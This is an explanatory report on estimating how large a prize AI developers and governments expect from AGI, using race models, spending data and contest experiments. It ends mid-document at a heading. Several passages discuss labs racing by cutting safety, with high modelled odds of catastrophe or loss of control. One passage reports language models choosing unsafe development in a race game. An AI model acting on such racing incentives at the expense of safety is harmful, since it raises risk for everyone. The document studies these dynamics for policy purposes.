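# How large a prize do AI developers, investors and governments expect from AGI? Reading it from spending, prices and statements

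## What the prize is and why people try to estimate it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build it. Writers on AI policy often describe the effort as a race with a prize for whoever finishes first. The prize can't be observed yet, so anyone estimating how large the competitors think it is has to use indirect evidence.

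The size of the prize depends on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, lists eight definitions in use. Some require only competence at most paid work, while a stricter one requires AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The report also distinguishes the date when a capability first exists inside a company from the date when customers use it widely. Most of the money presumably comes with wide use, and the delay can be short or very long. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, while productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began adopting it. If AGI spreads as slowly as electricity did, rivals will have years to catch up with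 the first developer before most of the revenue arrives.

### What a race model is

A race model is a formal model in which rivals choose their speed, spending or safety while they compete to develop a technology first. Economists built the early ones to study firms competing for the same patent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, defines a technological race as a competition in which the first company to develop the technology gets the largest reward. That reward is the prize, and it can be money, power or both. Many discussions assume that the race is winner-take-all, so the losers get nothing or almost nothing, but the paper uses the milder phrase "winner takes more".

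The prize spread, the gap between the winner's payoff and a loser's, drives behavior in these models. Suppose two labs are level and each can skip a round of safety testing. Skipping raises a lab's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent and adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. Let the winner's payoff be 100. If the loser gets 90, a lab that tests can expect 95 and a lab that skips can expect about 93.6, so it tests. If the loser gets nothing, testing yields 50 and skipping yields 53.9, so it skips, even though the winner's payoff hasn't changed. The rival has the same incentive. Once both skip, the odds are even again and each can expect about 48, less than the 50 each could expect if both tested.

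Formal models lead to the same conclusion. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave each team a level of "enmity". At zero, the team does not care who builds the first AI, and at one, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Lower enmity reduced the risk of disaster in every version of the model they solved. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. In their model, a smaller "winner's advantage" makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

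Both of these models set the winner's payoff at one and vary what the loser gets. This simplification matters little for decisions about risk. Multiplying every payoff in the testing example by a thousand would change no decision, because the risk a lab will accept depends on the spread relative to what a disaster would destroy. But chips and electricity have dollar prices, so a lab deciding how much to buy needs to know the spread in dollars. A dollar estimate of the prize can therefore be useful for working out how much a lab will spend, yet nearly useless for working out how much risk it will accept.

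One reason to estimate the prize, even as a range, is that its size may strongly affect how fast labs race and how likely a catastrophe is. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers a scenario where three racing labs go from automated coding to AI better than any human scientist in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If contest sensitivity, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning, is halved, the transition takes about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. Halving the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain would have the same effect, because the two enter the labs' decision only as a product. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they should not be read as estimates.

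### Four quantities that go by one name

People use "the prize" to mean four different quantities, and much confusion comes from quoting a figure for one as if it measured another.

- The total value of AGI is everything it would be worth to everybody, including users who get cheaper goods or better medicine.
- The developers' share is the part of that value which all developers together could turn into profit.
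- The first-place premium is what the first developer would earn beyond what the second earns.
- The cost of losing is how much worse off a firm or state in second place would be than it is today.

Refrigerators show how much the total value, the first-place premium and the cost of losing can differ. Most households would give up a great deal before they gave up their refrigerator, so the total value is huge. But several manufacturers sell similar machines, competition keeps the price close to the cost of building one, and few buyers could name the company that sold the first, so the first-place premium is close to nothing. The cost of losing fell hardest on the companies that delivered ice to homes, which weren't competing to make refrigerators but lost their whole trade.

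The same point applies to AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI creates $10 trillion of value a year and developers keep 5 percent, or $500 billion. If the leader earns $300 billion and the runner-up $200 billion, the first-place premium is $100 billion, one hundredth of the total value created. A lab willing to spend heavily to be in the industry might therefore spend relatively little to be first.

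History suggests that developers would capture less than 5 percent of the value of AGI. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that producers captured only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from technological advance between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the benefit went to consumers. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of that work, puts the innovators' share at about 2.2 percent of the total surplus. The digest also retells a parable about the dot-com years. If "new economy" firms could have kept 90 percent of the surplus from a burst of productivity growth, their value would have risen by some $6 trillion, which is close to what the stock market actually added to them between 1995 and 2000. A 90 percent share looks unrealistic given the historical figure. But that figure is an average over a whole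 economy, and AGI might be different. A developer that kept its best system private and used it to run its own businesses could keep a far larger share than one that sold access to everyone.

The first-place premium depends on how long a lead lasts and what the leader can do with it. Askell and colleagues list the usual sources of advantage: patents and secrecy, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They also list advantages for followers, who can free-ride on the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the regulations are clear. According to some of the literature they cite, these benefits often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues also raise the possibility that the race has no end and companies simply keep competing to stay ahead. In that case there would be no single prize, and the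 leader would earn a stream of profits for as long as its lead lasted.

A competitor may race for AGI even if winning offers it no gain, because losing would leave it worse off. A firm that expects its profits to stay the same if it wins and disappear if it loses would pay up to the whole value of its present business to win. An observer who saw only the spending might conclude that the firm expected a large gain. The prize spread in a race model therefore has to include both the first-place premium and whatever the winner keeps and the loser forfeits, such as an existing line of business or a country's security.

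Gan is unusually explicit about what the model includes. Each lab keeps some enterprise value if no catastrophe occurs, and the winner also gets a commercial prize. The labs' payoffs exclude customers' gains. In the baseline, the winner ends up with four times what each loser keeps. Gan had to assume this ratio because of the limits on inferring a prize from behavior.

### Inferring beliefs from what people pay for

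Economists often infer beliefs they cannot observe from behavior, a method they call revealed preference. For example, a driver who pays a $5 toll to save 20 minutes appears to value her time at $15 an hour or more. The method is appealing because the driver has to give up money, which she would not have to do in a survey.

The weakness is that an action reflects beliefs, aims and constraints together. The driver may have been late for a flight, or her employer may reimburse tolls. Manski (2004) explains in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so researchers usually assume the expectations and infer the preferences. A company that spends $10 billion on data centers and expects at least to break even might see a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion payoff, or a 50 percent chance of $20 billion. It might expect no new income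 and be protecting profits it already has. It may also have more cash than good ideas for investing it.

Race models have the same problem. In Gan's model, the speed at which labs race can be used to infer only the product of the prize share and the contest sensitivity, which is how much a head start helps a lab win. Labs would race equally hard for a large prize if a head start barely helped and for a small prize if a head start nearly decided the winner. Gan therefore chooses the prize share first and fits the sensitivity to it. Estimating the prize from observed speed would require independent evidence of how much a head start helps.

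Sarma and colleagues treat investment by the large technology firms as an implicit forecast of AGI, which they consider meaningful because the firms have money at stake. They give three reasons for caution. The biggest investors are often the firms making the boldest predictions, so their spending and their predictions are not independent evidence. Some firms may be spending because falling behind would be catastrophic, whatever they think about when AGI will arrive. And a few very rich companies may have nowhere else as attractive to invest. None of these reasons shows that the firms expect a small prize, but each makes their spending weaker evidence of what they believe.

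Manski's remedy, asking people for their probabilities directly, would help here too if the people with the best information answered candidly. Executives do talk about what AGI will be worth, but often to people they want money from. Even a candid answer would reveal only what the speaker expects, which could be wrong. Such an error would matter a lot to anyone who wants to know whether the money is well spent, but hardly at all for predicting a race, because, as Roussel and colleagues note, players base their decisions on the payoffs they perceive rather than the real ones.

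### Who is racing, and what each stands to gain

Hyperscalers are companies that run computing infrastructure at very large scale: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Much of the visible money is their capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power equipment. A hyperscaler that rents out computing power can profit from AGI without building it, as long as the companies that do build it are its customers. The developers' share may matter more to such a hyperscaler than the first-place premium. Several hyperscalers also have older businesses, such as search or office software, that a rival's AI could damage, so what they could lose matters too.

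Frontier labs develop the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known independent ones, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is why Alphabet appears on both lists. An independent lab has little other business to fall back on, so the gap between first and second place should matter more to it than to a company like Alphabet. But it may want more than profit. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and in 2018 it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. Taken at face value, the promise implies that OpenAI would lose little by coming second to such a project, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would still keep it.

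Outside investors include shareholders, venture funds and lenders. A fund with equal stakes in the two leading labs has no reason to care which of them wins, because its loss on one offsets its gain on the other. It needs developers as a group to capture a large share of the prize. A lender only needs the borrower to survive and repay, and gets nothing extra if the borrower comes to dominate the world economy.

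Governments would collect taxes rather than profits from AGI, and those that speak of an AI race mostly have security in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes the idea that the United States should race, says this idea assumes, among other things, that AGI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) finds that calls to race toward superintelligence rest on the military version of this claim. It adds that advantage is relative, so the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive edge if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. A government that believes in such an edge will expect enormous harm from losing the race, even if the commercial prize is modest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials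 in such a government could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of the technology.

AI developers, investors and governments want different things, so they can make different decisions even when they share a forecast. Equal amounts of capital expenditure by Microsoft, venture capital and defense spending can also reflect different forecasts of the prize.

Some evidence comes from laboratory contests, in which experimenters set the prize and observe how hard people compete for it. Other evidence comes from data center budgets, the prices and contract terms on which investors fund AI developers, stock and bond market reactions to AI news, executives' claims in public and in legal filings, and government budgets. Records of how quickly rivals match a leading model, and how fast prices then fall, are more direct evidence of the first-place premium.

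## How race models turn a prize into spending, and how to reverse the calculation

To infer the size of a prize from spending, we need a rule for how much competitors will spend to win a prize of a given size. The simplest rule comes from a contest model that the economist Gordon Tullock devised to study lobbying. It works like a raffle in which spending buys tickets. A firm that does a third of the total spending has a one-in-three chance of winning, and no firm's spending is refunded.

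### From a prize to spending

Let n equal firms compete. The winner's payoff is W, each loser's is L, and the prize spread is W − L. A firm that spends x wins with probability

p = xʳ ÷ (the sum of xʳ over all n firms).

The exponent r is the contest sensitivity. At r = 1 the contest is the raffle. A firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 59 percent of the time at r = ½, 67 percent at r = 1 and 80 percent at r = 2.

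The firm's expected payoff is pW + (1 − p)L − x, which rearranges to

L + p(W − L) − x.

The firm gets at least L whether it wins or loses, so L affects its spending only by changing the spread. It should keep spending until one more dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of extra chance. One more dollar raises p by r·p(1 − p)/x, so the firm stops where

r·p(1 − p)(W − L)/x = 1.

Equal firms spend equal amounts, which makes p equal to 1/n and p(1 − p) equal to (n − 1)/n². Each firm therefore spends

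x = r(n − 1)(W − L)/n².

With two firms, r = 1 and a spread of $100, each firm spends $25. This is true whether the winner gains $100 and the loser gains nothing, or the winner keeps what it has and the loser loses $100. Adding $1,000 to both payoffs doesn't change the spending. An observer who knows n and r can therefore calculate the spread from the spending, but not W or L individually.

Together, the n firms spend r(n − 1)(W − L)/n, which is 80 percent of the spread for five firms at r = 1. The formula holds only if r is at most n/(n − 1), or 1.25 for five firms. Above that, a firm spending the formula's amount would expect to do better by spending nothing.

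In the extreme case, an all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins and the losers still pay. A rival could beat any fixed amount by a dollar, so in equilibrium firms choose their spending at random. Each firm must expect the same profit from every amount it might choose, and the lowest amounts almost never win, so each firm breaks even on average. Because one firm always wins the spread, expected total spending must equal it. The more reliably the highest spender wins, the more of the prize firms spend competing for it, so the same spending implies a smaller prize.

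### From spending back to a prize

Suppose five firms spend a total of about $2.45 trillion (the basis for this figure is in the evidence on data center spending). At r = 1, the spread is 5/4 of that total, or about $3.1 trillion.

That calculation assumes that the firms are sure the prize exists and that they spend every dollar to win it. Let q be the probability they give to the prize existing at all, and f the fraction of their spending that is race spending. Then

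W − L = f × total spending × n ÷ (q × r × (n − 1)).

| Assumption changed, all else as in the first row | Implied prize spread |
|---|---|
| None: r = 1, certain prize, all spending is race spending | $3.1 trillion |
| All-pay auction | $2.45 trillion |
| Contest half as sensitive (r = ½) | $6.1 trillion |
| Prize has a 10 percent chance of existing | $31 trillion |
| One fifth of the spending is race spending | $0.6 trillion |
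| 10 percent chance and one fifth race spending | $6.1 trillion |

The largest figure is fifty times the smallest, even though every row is consistent with the same $2.45 trillion in spending. The choice of contest matters less than q and f, which can't be inferred from the spending total. Evidence about f has to come from what the data centers earn from ordinary customers, and evidence about q has to come from what the firms believe about AGI.

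The formula also treats the spread as if it were received on the day of the spending. If the prize is ten years away and the firms discount at 10 percent a year, it has to be 2.6 times as large when it arrives, which turns $3.1 trillion into about $8 trillion. But the formula also assumes that firms spend what is best for them given what their rivals spend, and people in contest experiments usually spend more than that. If executives do the same, the calculation overstates the prize they have in mind.

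### What patent races add

Patent-race theory gives the raffle a footing in how research works. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, let each of n identical firms make a single investment that buys a random completion date. A larger investment makes an early date more likely, and the earliest date takes the whole prize. If a firm's rate of discovery is h, its rivals' rates add up to a and the interest rate is i, its expected payoff is

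(value of the prize) × h/(a + h + i) − investment.

When i is much smaller than the discovery rates, the fraction is approximately the firm's share of the total discovery rate. If h is also proportional to xʳ, Loury's race becomes a Tullock contest in which losers get nothing. The contest sensitivity r then describes how quickly returns to research spending diminish, which researchers can at least study.

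Each firm in Loury's model invests less as more firms enter, yet the first discovery comes sooner. Similarly, in the raffle with a spread of $100, two firms spend $25 each, or $50 in total, while five spend $16 each, or $80 in total. A lab that cuts its budget after new rivals appear may therefore still think the prize is as large as before. Loury's firms also invest more than would be best for them jointly, because each ignores how its effort reduces the others' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition in research can push innovation past the socially optimal level. They added that a monopolist can sometimes profit by preempting potential competitors, in which case it may be spending mainly to avoid a loss.

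Patent races also weaken the rule that effort depends only on the spread. In a Tullock contest, somebody collects the same prize at the same time, however little the firms spend. In a patent race, nobody collects anything until somebody succeeds, so a firm also spends to bring that date forward. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives an example with two firms and a winner's payoff of 0.23. If the loser gets nothing, each firm's effort is 0.167. If the loser can copy the winner at once for free and also gets 0.23, the spread is zero, but effort falls only to 0.073. Because costs rise with the square of effort, each firm still spends about 19 percent as much per year as when the loser gets nothing. Anyone applying a Tullock formula to that spending would wrongly infer a prize for being first.

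Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, pointed out that in Loury's model and several like it, past research doesn't affect a firm's current chance of discovery, so no firm can build up a lead and the firms aren't really racing. When past research does count, a follower that can't jump ahead may quit even if its chance is almost as good as the leader's. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race with uncertain progress, in which the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap closes. In an earlier model, from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the size of the gap had no such effect for much of the race, and the eventual winner often behaved exactly as if it had no rival.

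These results make it risky to apply an equal-firms formula to AI labs. Spending could fall because one lab has pulled ahead, even if the prize is unchanged. A laggard might spend little because its odds are poor rather than because the prize is small, and a clear leader might be spending what it would spend if it had no rivals.

### When the cost of racing is risk

Many AI race models leave out money and have labs compete by cutting safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI and avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. In dollar terms, e would be the prize spread divided by what the winner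 would lose in a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams choose a safety level s of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2. If enmity is halved, two teams choose complete safety. Reducing safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, so 1/μ is the equivalent of contest sensitivity. Someone who observed s could work out only the ratio e/μ, so the prize and the sensitivity are as hard to separate here as in Gan's model. The Tullock formula has the same problem, because spending depends on r multiplied by the spread.

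Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose that the two fully hostile teams pledge half of such profits, and that each values a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents, whoever gives it. The winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.8 and the loser's rises from 0 to 0.3. Scaling both payoffs down by the same proportion would not change safety, but the pledge narrows the gap between them from 100 percent of the winner's payoff to 62.5 percent, so safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

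*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes an explicit prize, B, which goes to the first developer to complete a set number of rounds. Each round also brings a small benefit, b. A developer that ignores safety moves s times as fast (s now stands for speed) but faces a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers in this game copy strategies that have worked well for others instead of calculating an equilibrium.

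Suppose the race is short enough for the prize, B, to dominate the payoffs. Two careful developers split B. Two careless developers also split it, but they finish s times as fast and lose the prize with probability p, so they earn s(1 − p) times as much per round on average. Both would be better off careful if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent when s is 1.5. But careful conduct spreads only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent, because a careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize. B cancels out of both calculations, so neither threshold depends on the size of the prize. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, developers end up careless although all would earn more if all were careful.

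The prize does help determine whether the race counts as short. In the main example of Han and colleagues, the prize B is 10,000 and the benefit b from each round is 4. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than b. Over a million rounds, it is worth 0.01 a round, and b determines what developers do. Doubling B in the 100-round race would move neither threshold, so observing careless developers would support only the rough conclusion that the prize per round is large compared with current earnings.

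Even that inference depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) kept B at 10,000 and varied the network of rivals. When a few developers had many rivals and most had few, carelessness became much less common for almost all the risks and speeds they tried.

### Gan's three labs

Gan's November 2026 paper comes closest to reversing a race model for today's AI labs. It models three labs during the takeoff, the period from automated coding to superhuman science. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, with safety fixed at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, and labs that reach superhuman science earlier have better odds of winning the prize.

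The model turns on what Gan calls the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe. Labs that set a common pace to maximize their joint payoff accept the delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab demands more. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which raises the hurdle to 0.75 percent, and delay also costs it some of its chance at the prize. For N labs with discount rate δ, contest sensitivity κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, the hurdle is

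Nδ + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan then assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. At that pace the value of a month is 8.3 percent, and the contest must account for the 7.5 percentage points that discounting and the shared hazard don't explain. With three labs, κπ must be about 3.75 percent a month. Gan assumes that π is one half, which makes κ 0.075. A one-year head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third of the time.

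The paper therefore assumes the racing speed and solves for the incentive that would produce it, rather than measuring the prize. In Gan's baseline, the winner ends up with four times what a loser keeps. The same equation also fits a winner with ten times as much if a one-year lead multiplies the odds by only 1.8, or losers who keep almost nothing if it multiplies them by about 1.6. An independent estimate of κ would not give a dollar figure either, because labs in this model go faster by accepting more risk, not by spending more money.

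If the labs follow a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the share of computing power spent on research falls to 0.06 percent, the takeoff takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent. How much of that difference comes from the prize depends on which change is made first in the calculation. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk if it is done first, but only 39 percent if each lab already has to count all the hazard from its own research.

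With κ fixed, a larger prize sharply increases the share of computing power that racing labs put into research in the model. At a prize share of 25 percent, they put in 8 percent. At 75 percent, they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and finish in 14.6 months with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. An observer who saw labs at that ceiling could infer only a minimum for the prize, since a larger one couldn't make them go any faster. Adding labs also increases the share put into research. With the prize and each lab's enterprise value held fixed, two labs put in 11 percent and four hit the ceiling.

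The incentive Gan infers also depends heavily on how dangerous the labs think speed is. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, the value of a month at the racing pace drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. The contest then has to supply only about an eighth as much. If the chance is below about 11.8 percent, no positive prize fits. Discounting and the shared hazard alone would push labs past 50 percent research, so their speed would be no evidence that they expected a prize. I think this is the most damaging problem with inferring a prize from the pace of AI research, because labs' private estimates of the risk are about as hard to observe as the prize.

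The fit fails for a different reason when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. In a nine-month takeoff, 50 percent research satisfies the equation but is worse than any nearby share, and a lab would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing at full speed. The fit also fails if Gan's assumed chance of catastrophe remaining after a 12-month pause exceeds about 49 percent, or if the assumed share of the hazard that comes from having a powerful model at all, rather than from training a stronger one, exceeds about 79 percent.

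In Gan's model, open-sourcing research can slow labs down even when the prize is enormous. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, so each has the same chance of the prize whatever it does. Each lab's research also moves all three labs forward together, so each weighs the whole hazard it adds. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule, although the prize is as large as before. Removing the contest alone, with findings still private, would give a takeoff of 55 months. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each lab still gains as much from speeding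 up.

Labs' reactions to one another might be better evidence of the size of the prize than their speed. In Gan's model of three labs, when one slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the winner's payoff is more than four times a loser's, and speed up if it is less. Similarly, a firm in Doraszelski's patent race responds to a rival's extra effort with more of its own if losing is worth less than staying in the race, and with less if losing is worth more. The test would be hard to run on real labs because reactions can also depend on how much a rival slows. At Gan's baseline, where the winner's payoff is exactly four times a loser's, a slight slowdown produces no reaction, but if one lab drops to 0.06 percent research, the other two drop from 50 to 35 percent.

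## Laboratory contests in which the prize is known

In a laboratory contest the experimenter sets the prize, so we can infer the prize from spending and check the answer. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012) had people compete in Tullock raffles for a prize that was always 50. With two players, the contest formula predicts that each will spend 12.5, but they spent 21.5 on average. Someone who knew only the rules and the spending would have inferred a prize of 86. Groups of three spent 16.1 each, which implies a prize of 72, and groups of four spent 21.7 each, which implies 116.

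Overspending on this scale is normal. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of raffle-like contests, including this one. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, which is what would be best for each player if the others spent it too. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent. In one experiment, groups of four spent a total of 175 competing for a prize of 120, although the formula never predicts total spending above the prize.

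Players overspend in some kinds of contest, but not all. In rank-order tournaments, where the prize goes to whoever has the highest total of effort and luck, average effort is close to what theory predicts.

### Why players overspend

Some of the excess comes from mistakes. A player who doesn't understand the game and picks an amount at random will spend half of the budget on average, so a larger budget should raise spending even if the prize stays the same. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where theory predicts that each player will spend 22.5. Players who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and players who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. The two studies that found no significant overspending both kept budgets below the prize. In one, players could spend at most 20 on a prize of 72, and they spent 9.4 when theory predicted 13.5.

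Overspending also tends to grow with the number of players. In an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy, it was 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) revisits earlier analyses of the same 30 contests, which also found more overspending in larger groups. A larger budget relative to the prize raised overspending only up to a point.

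Players may keep overspending because it costs them little. If four players compete for 120 and each spends 22.5, each can expect a profit of 7.5. A player who spends 45 while the others spend 22.5 still expects a profit of 3. Because a player wins either 120 or nothing, they learn little from a few rounds about whether spending less would have been better.

Many players also seem to enjoy winning. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120, Sheremeta offered players one more contest, this time with a prize of zero, and over 40 percent paid to enter it. Those who spent more in this contest had also tended to spend more in the earlier rounds. Some who paid may have been confused or felt that the experimenter expected them to spend something.

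Concern for relative standing is another possible cause. A player who wants to finish ahead of the others gains from their losses as well as from winning. Mago, Savikhin and Sheremeta estimated that 67 percent of their subjects behaved as if they cared about relative standing. Players who dislike risk or losses, by contrast, spend less than the rest. Sheremeta considers it an open question which causes matter most.

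### Whether spending rises in proportion to the prize

The cause of the excess determines how to correct an estimate for a much larger prize. Suppose each player values winning itself at 86, on top of a prize of 120. Players then behave as if the prize were 206, which produces an excess of 72 percent. If the prize doubles to 240 and the enjoyment of winning stays at 86, spending rises by only 58 percent and the excess falls to 36 percent. With a prize of 12,000, the excess would be under 1 percent. But if the enjoyment of winning grows in proportion to the prize, the excess would stay at 72 percent at any prize size.

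Players' willingness to pay for a prize of zero suggests that at least part of the enjoyment does not depend on the size of the prize. Sheremeta's summary of the 30 studies contains no pair of results in which only the prize changed. The closest comparison is between two players competing for 60 and four players competing for 120, each with a budget of 60. The excess was slightly under a third for the smaller prize and about a third for the larger one, so spending rose roughly as the formula predicts. However, larger groups tend to overspend more, while a budget of only half the prize, as in the larger contest, tends to reduce overspending. These two effects may have canceled out.

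### Patent races in the laboratory

AI labs can see who is ahead and adjust their effort, which a one-round raffle doesn't allow. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, which predicts that leaders try harder than followers and that effort rises when the race is close. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, as the model predicts, but players in general also invested more as they progressed, which the model doesn't explain. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the results gave the theory only limited support.

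The prize in such a race is fixed from the start, so spending can climb for years without anyone expecting a larger prize. AI companies' rising budgets could mean that they expect a larger prize than before, or only that they think the race is closer to its end.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran a newer experiment in which pairs raced with no fixed end date and could see each other's position. Average effort was highest when players were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. These results agree with Harris and Vickers better than Zizzo's do. In both experiments, a player's effort depended on the state of the race as well as on the prize, so spending at a single moment is a poor guide to the size of the prize.

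### An AI race for a prize of £2

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people competed by taking risks instead of spending money. Pairs of online participants played rival companies. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The participant who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied participants got 50 each. Participants also earned points in each round, and an Unsafe choice always earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one.

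A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all of their earnings to a setback. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10 percent for 98 participants, 60 percent for 105 and 90 percent for 138. Losers never suffered a setback.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They added the 10 percent group later. That group chose Unsafe more often, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.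 The adjustment matters because 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two participants who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that participant wins the whole prize and faces a setback risk of only 10 percent, even when the maximum is 90 percent, so their expected payoff is about 99 points. But the rival can do the same, and if both always choose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90 percent, each can expect only about 7 points.

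The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weak. The effect of being behind comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody predicted in advance. In one statistical model, participants who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the result barely reaches significance (p = 0.048). It is not significant when the model leaves out each participant's first choice. In a simpler model that doesn't separate cases by the previous round's choices, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction and not significant.

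Even if the effect were solid, fear of falling behind need not have caused it. A participant who was sure to lose should always have chosen Unsafe, because it earned more points each round and losers never suffered setbacks. In the patent-race experiments, by contrast, a follower's extra effort cost money whether or not it led to a win, which could help explain why followers tried least in Kassab and Xie's experiment.

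The rival's last move predicted Unsafe choices better than position in the race did. In the simpler model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. The model that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance allows for some pairs being more careless than others throughout. In that model, the association is weaker and just short of statistical significance. They also caution against reading these associations as causal.

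The prize was 100 points in every race, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to a larger one. A prize ten times as large might have made little difference, because a setback would also have destroyed about ten times as much. Every participant also had a rival, so the results do not show how many would have chosen Unsafe without competition.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in August 2026, again for a prize of 100, and added versions with three to five players. Models with similar overall shares of Unsafe choices could react differently to risk, to a rival's moves and to their position in the race. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recall the rules but not keep track of the race, and supplying correct arithmetic or changing the answer labels could alter their later choices.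 The results show that players facing the same rules and prize can act very differently, but they are not evidence about how firms behave, and Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested.

### Correcting an estimate for overspending

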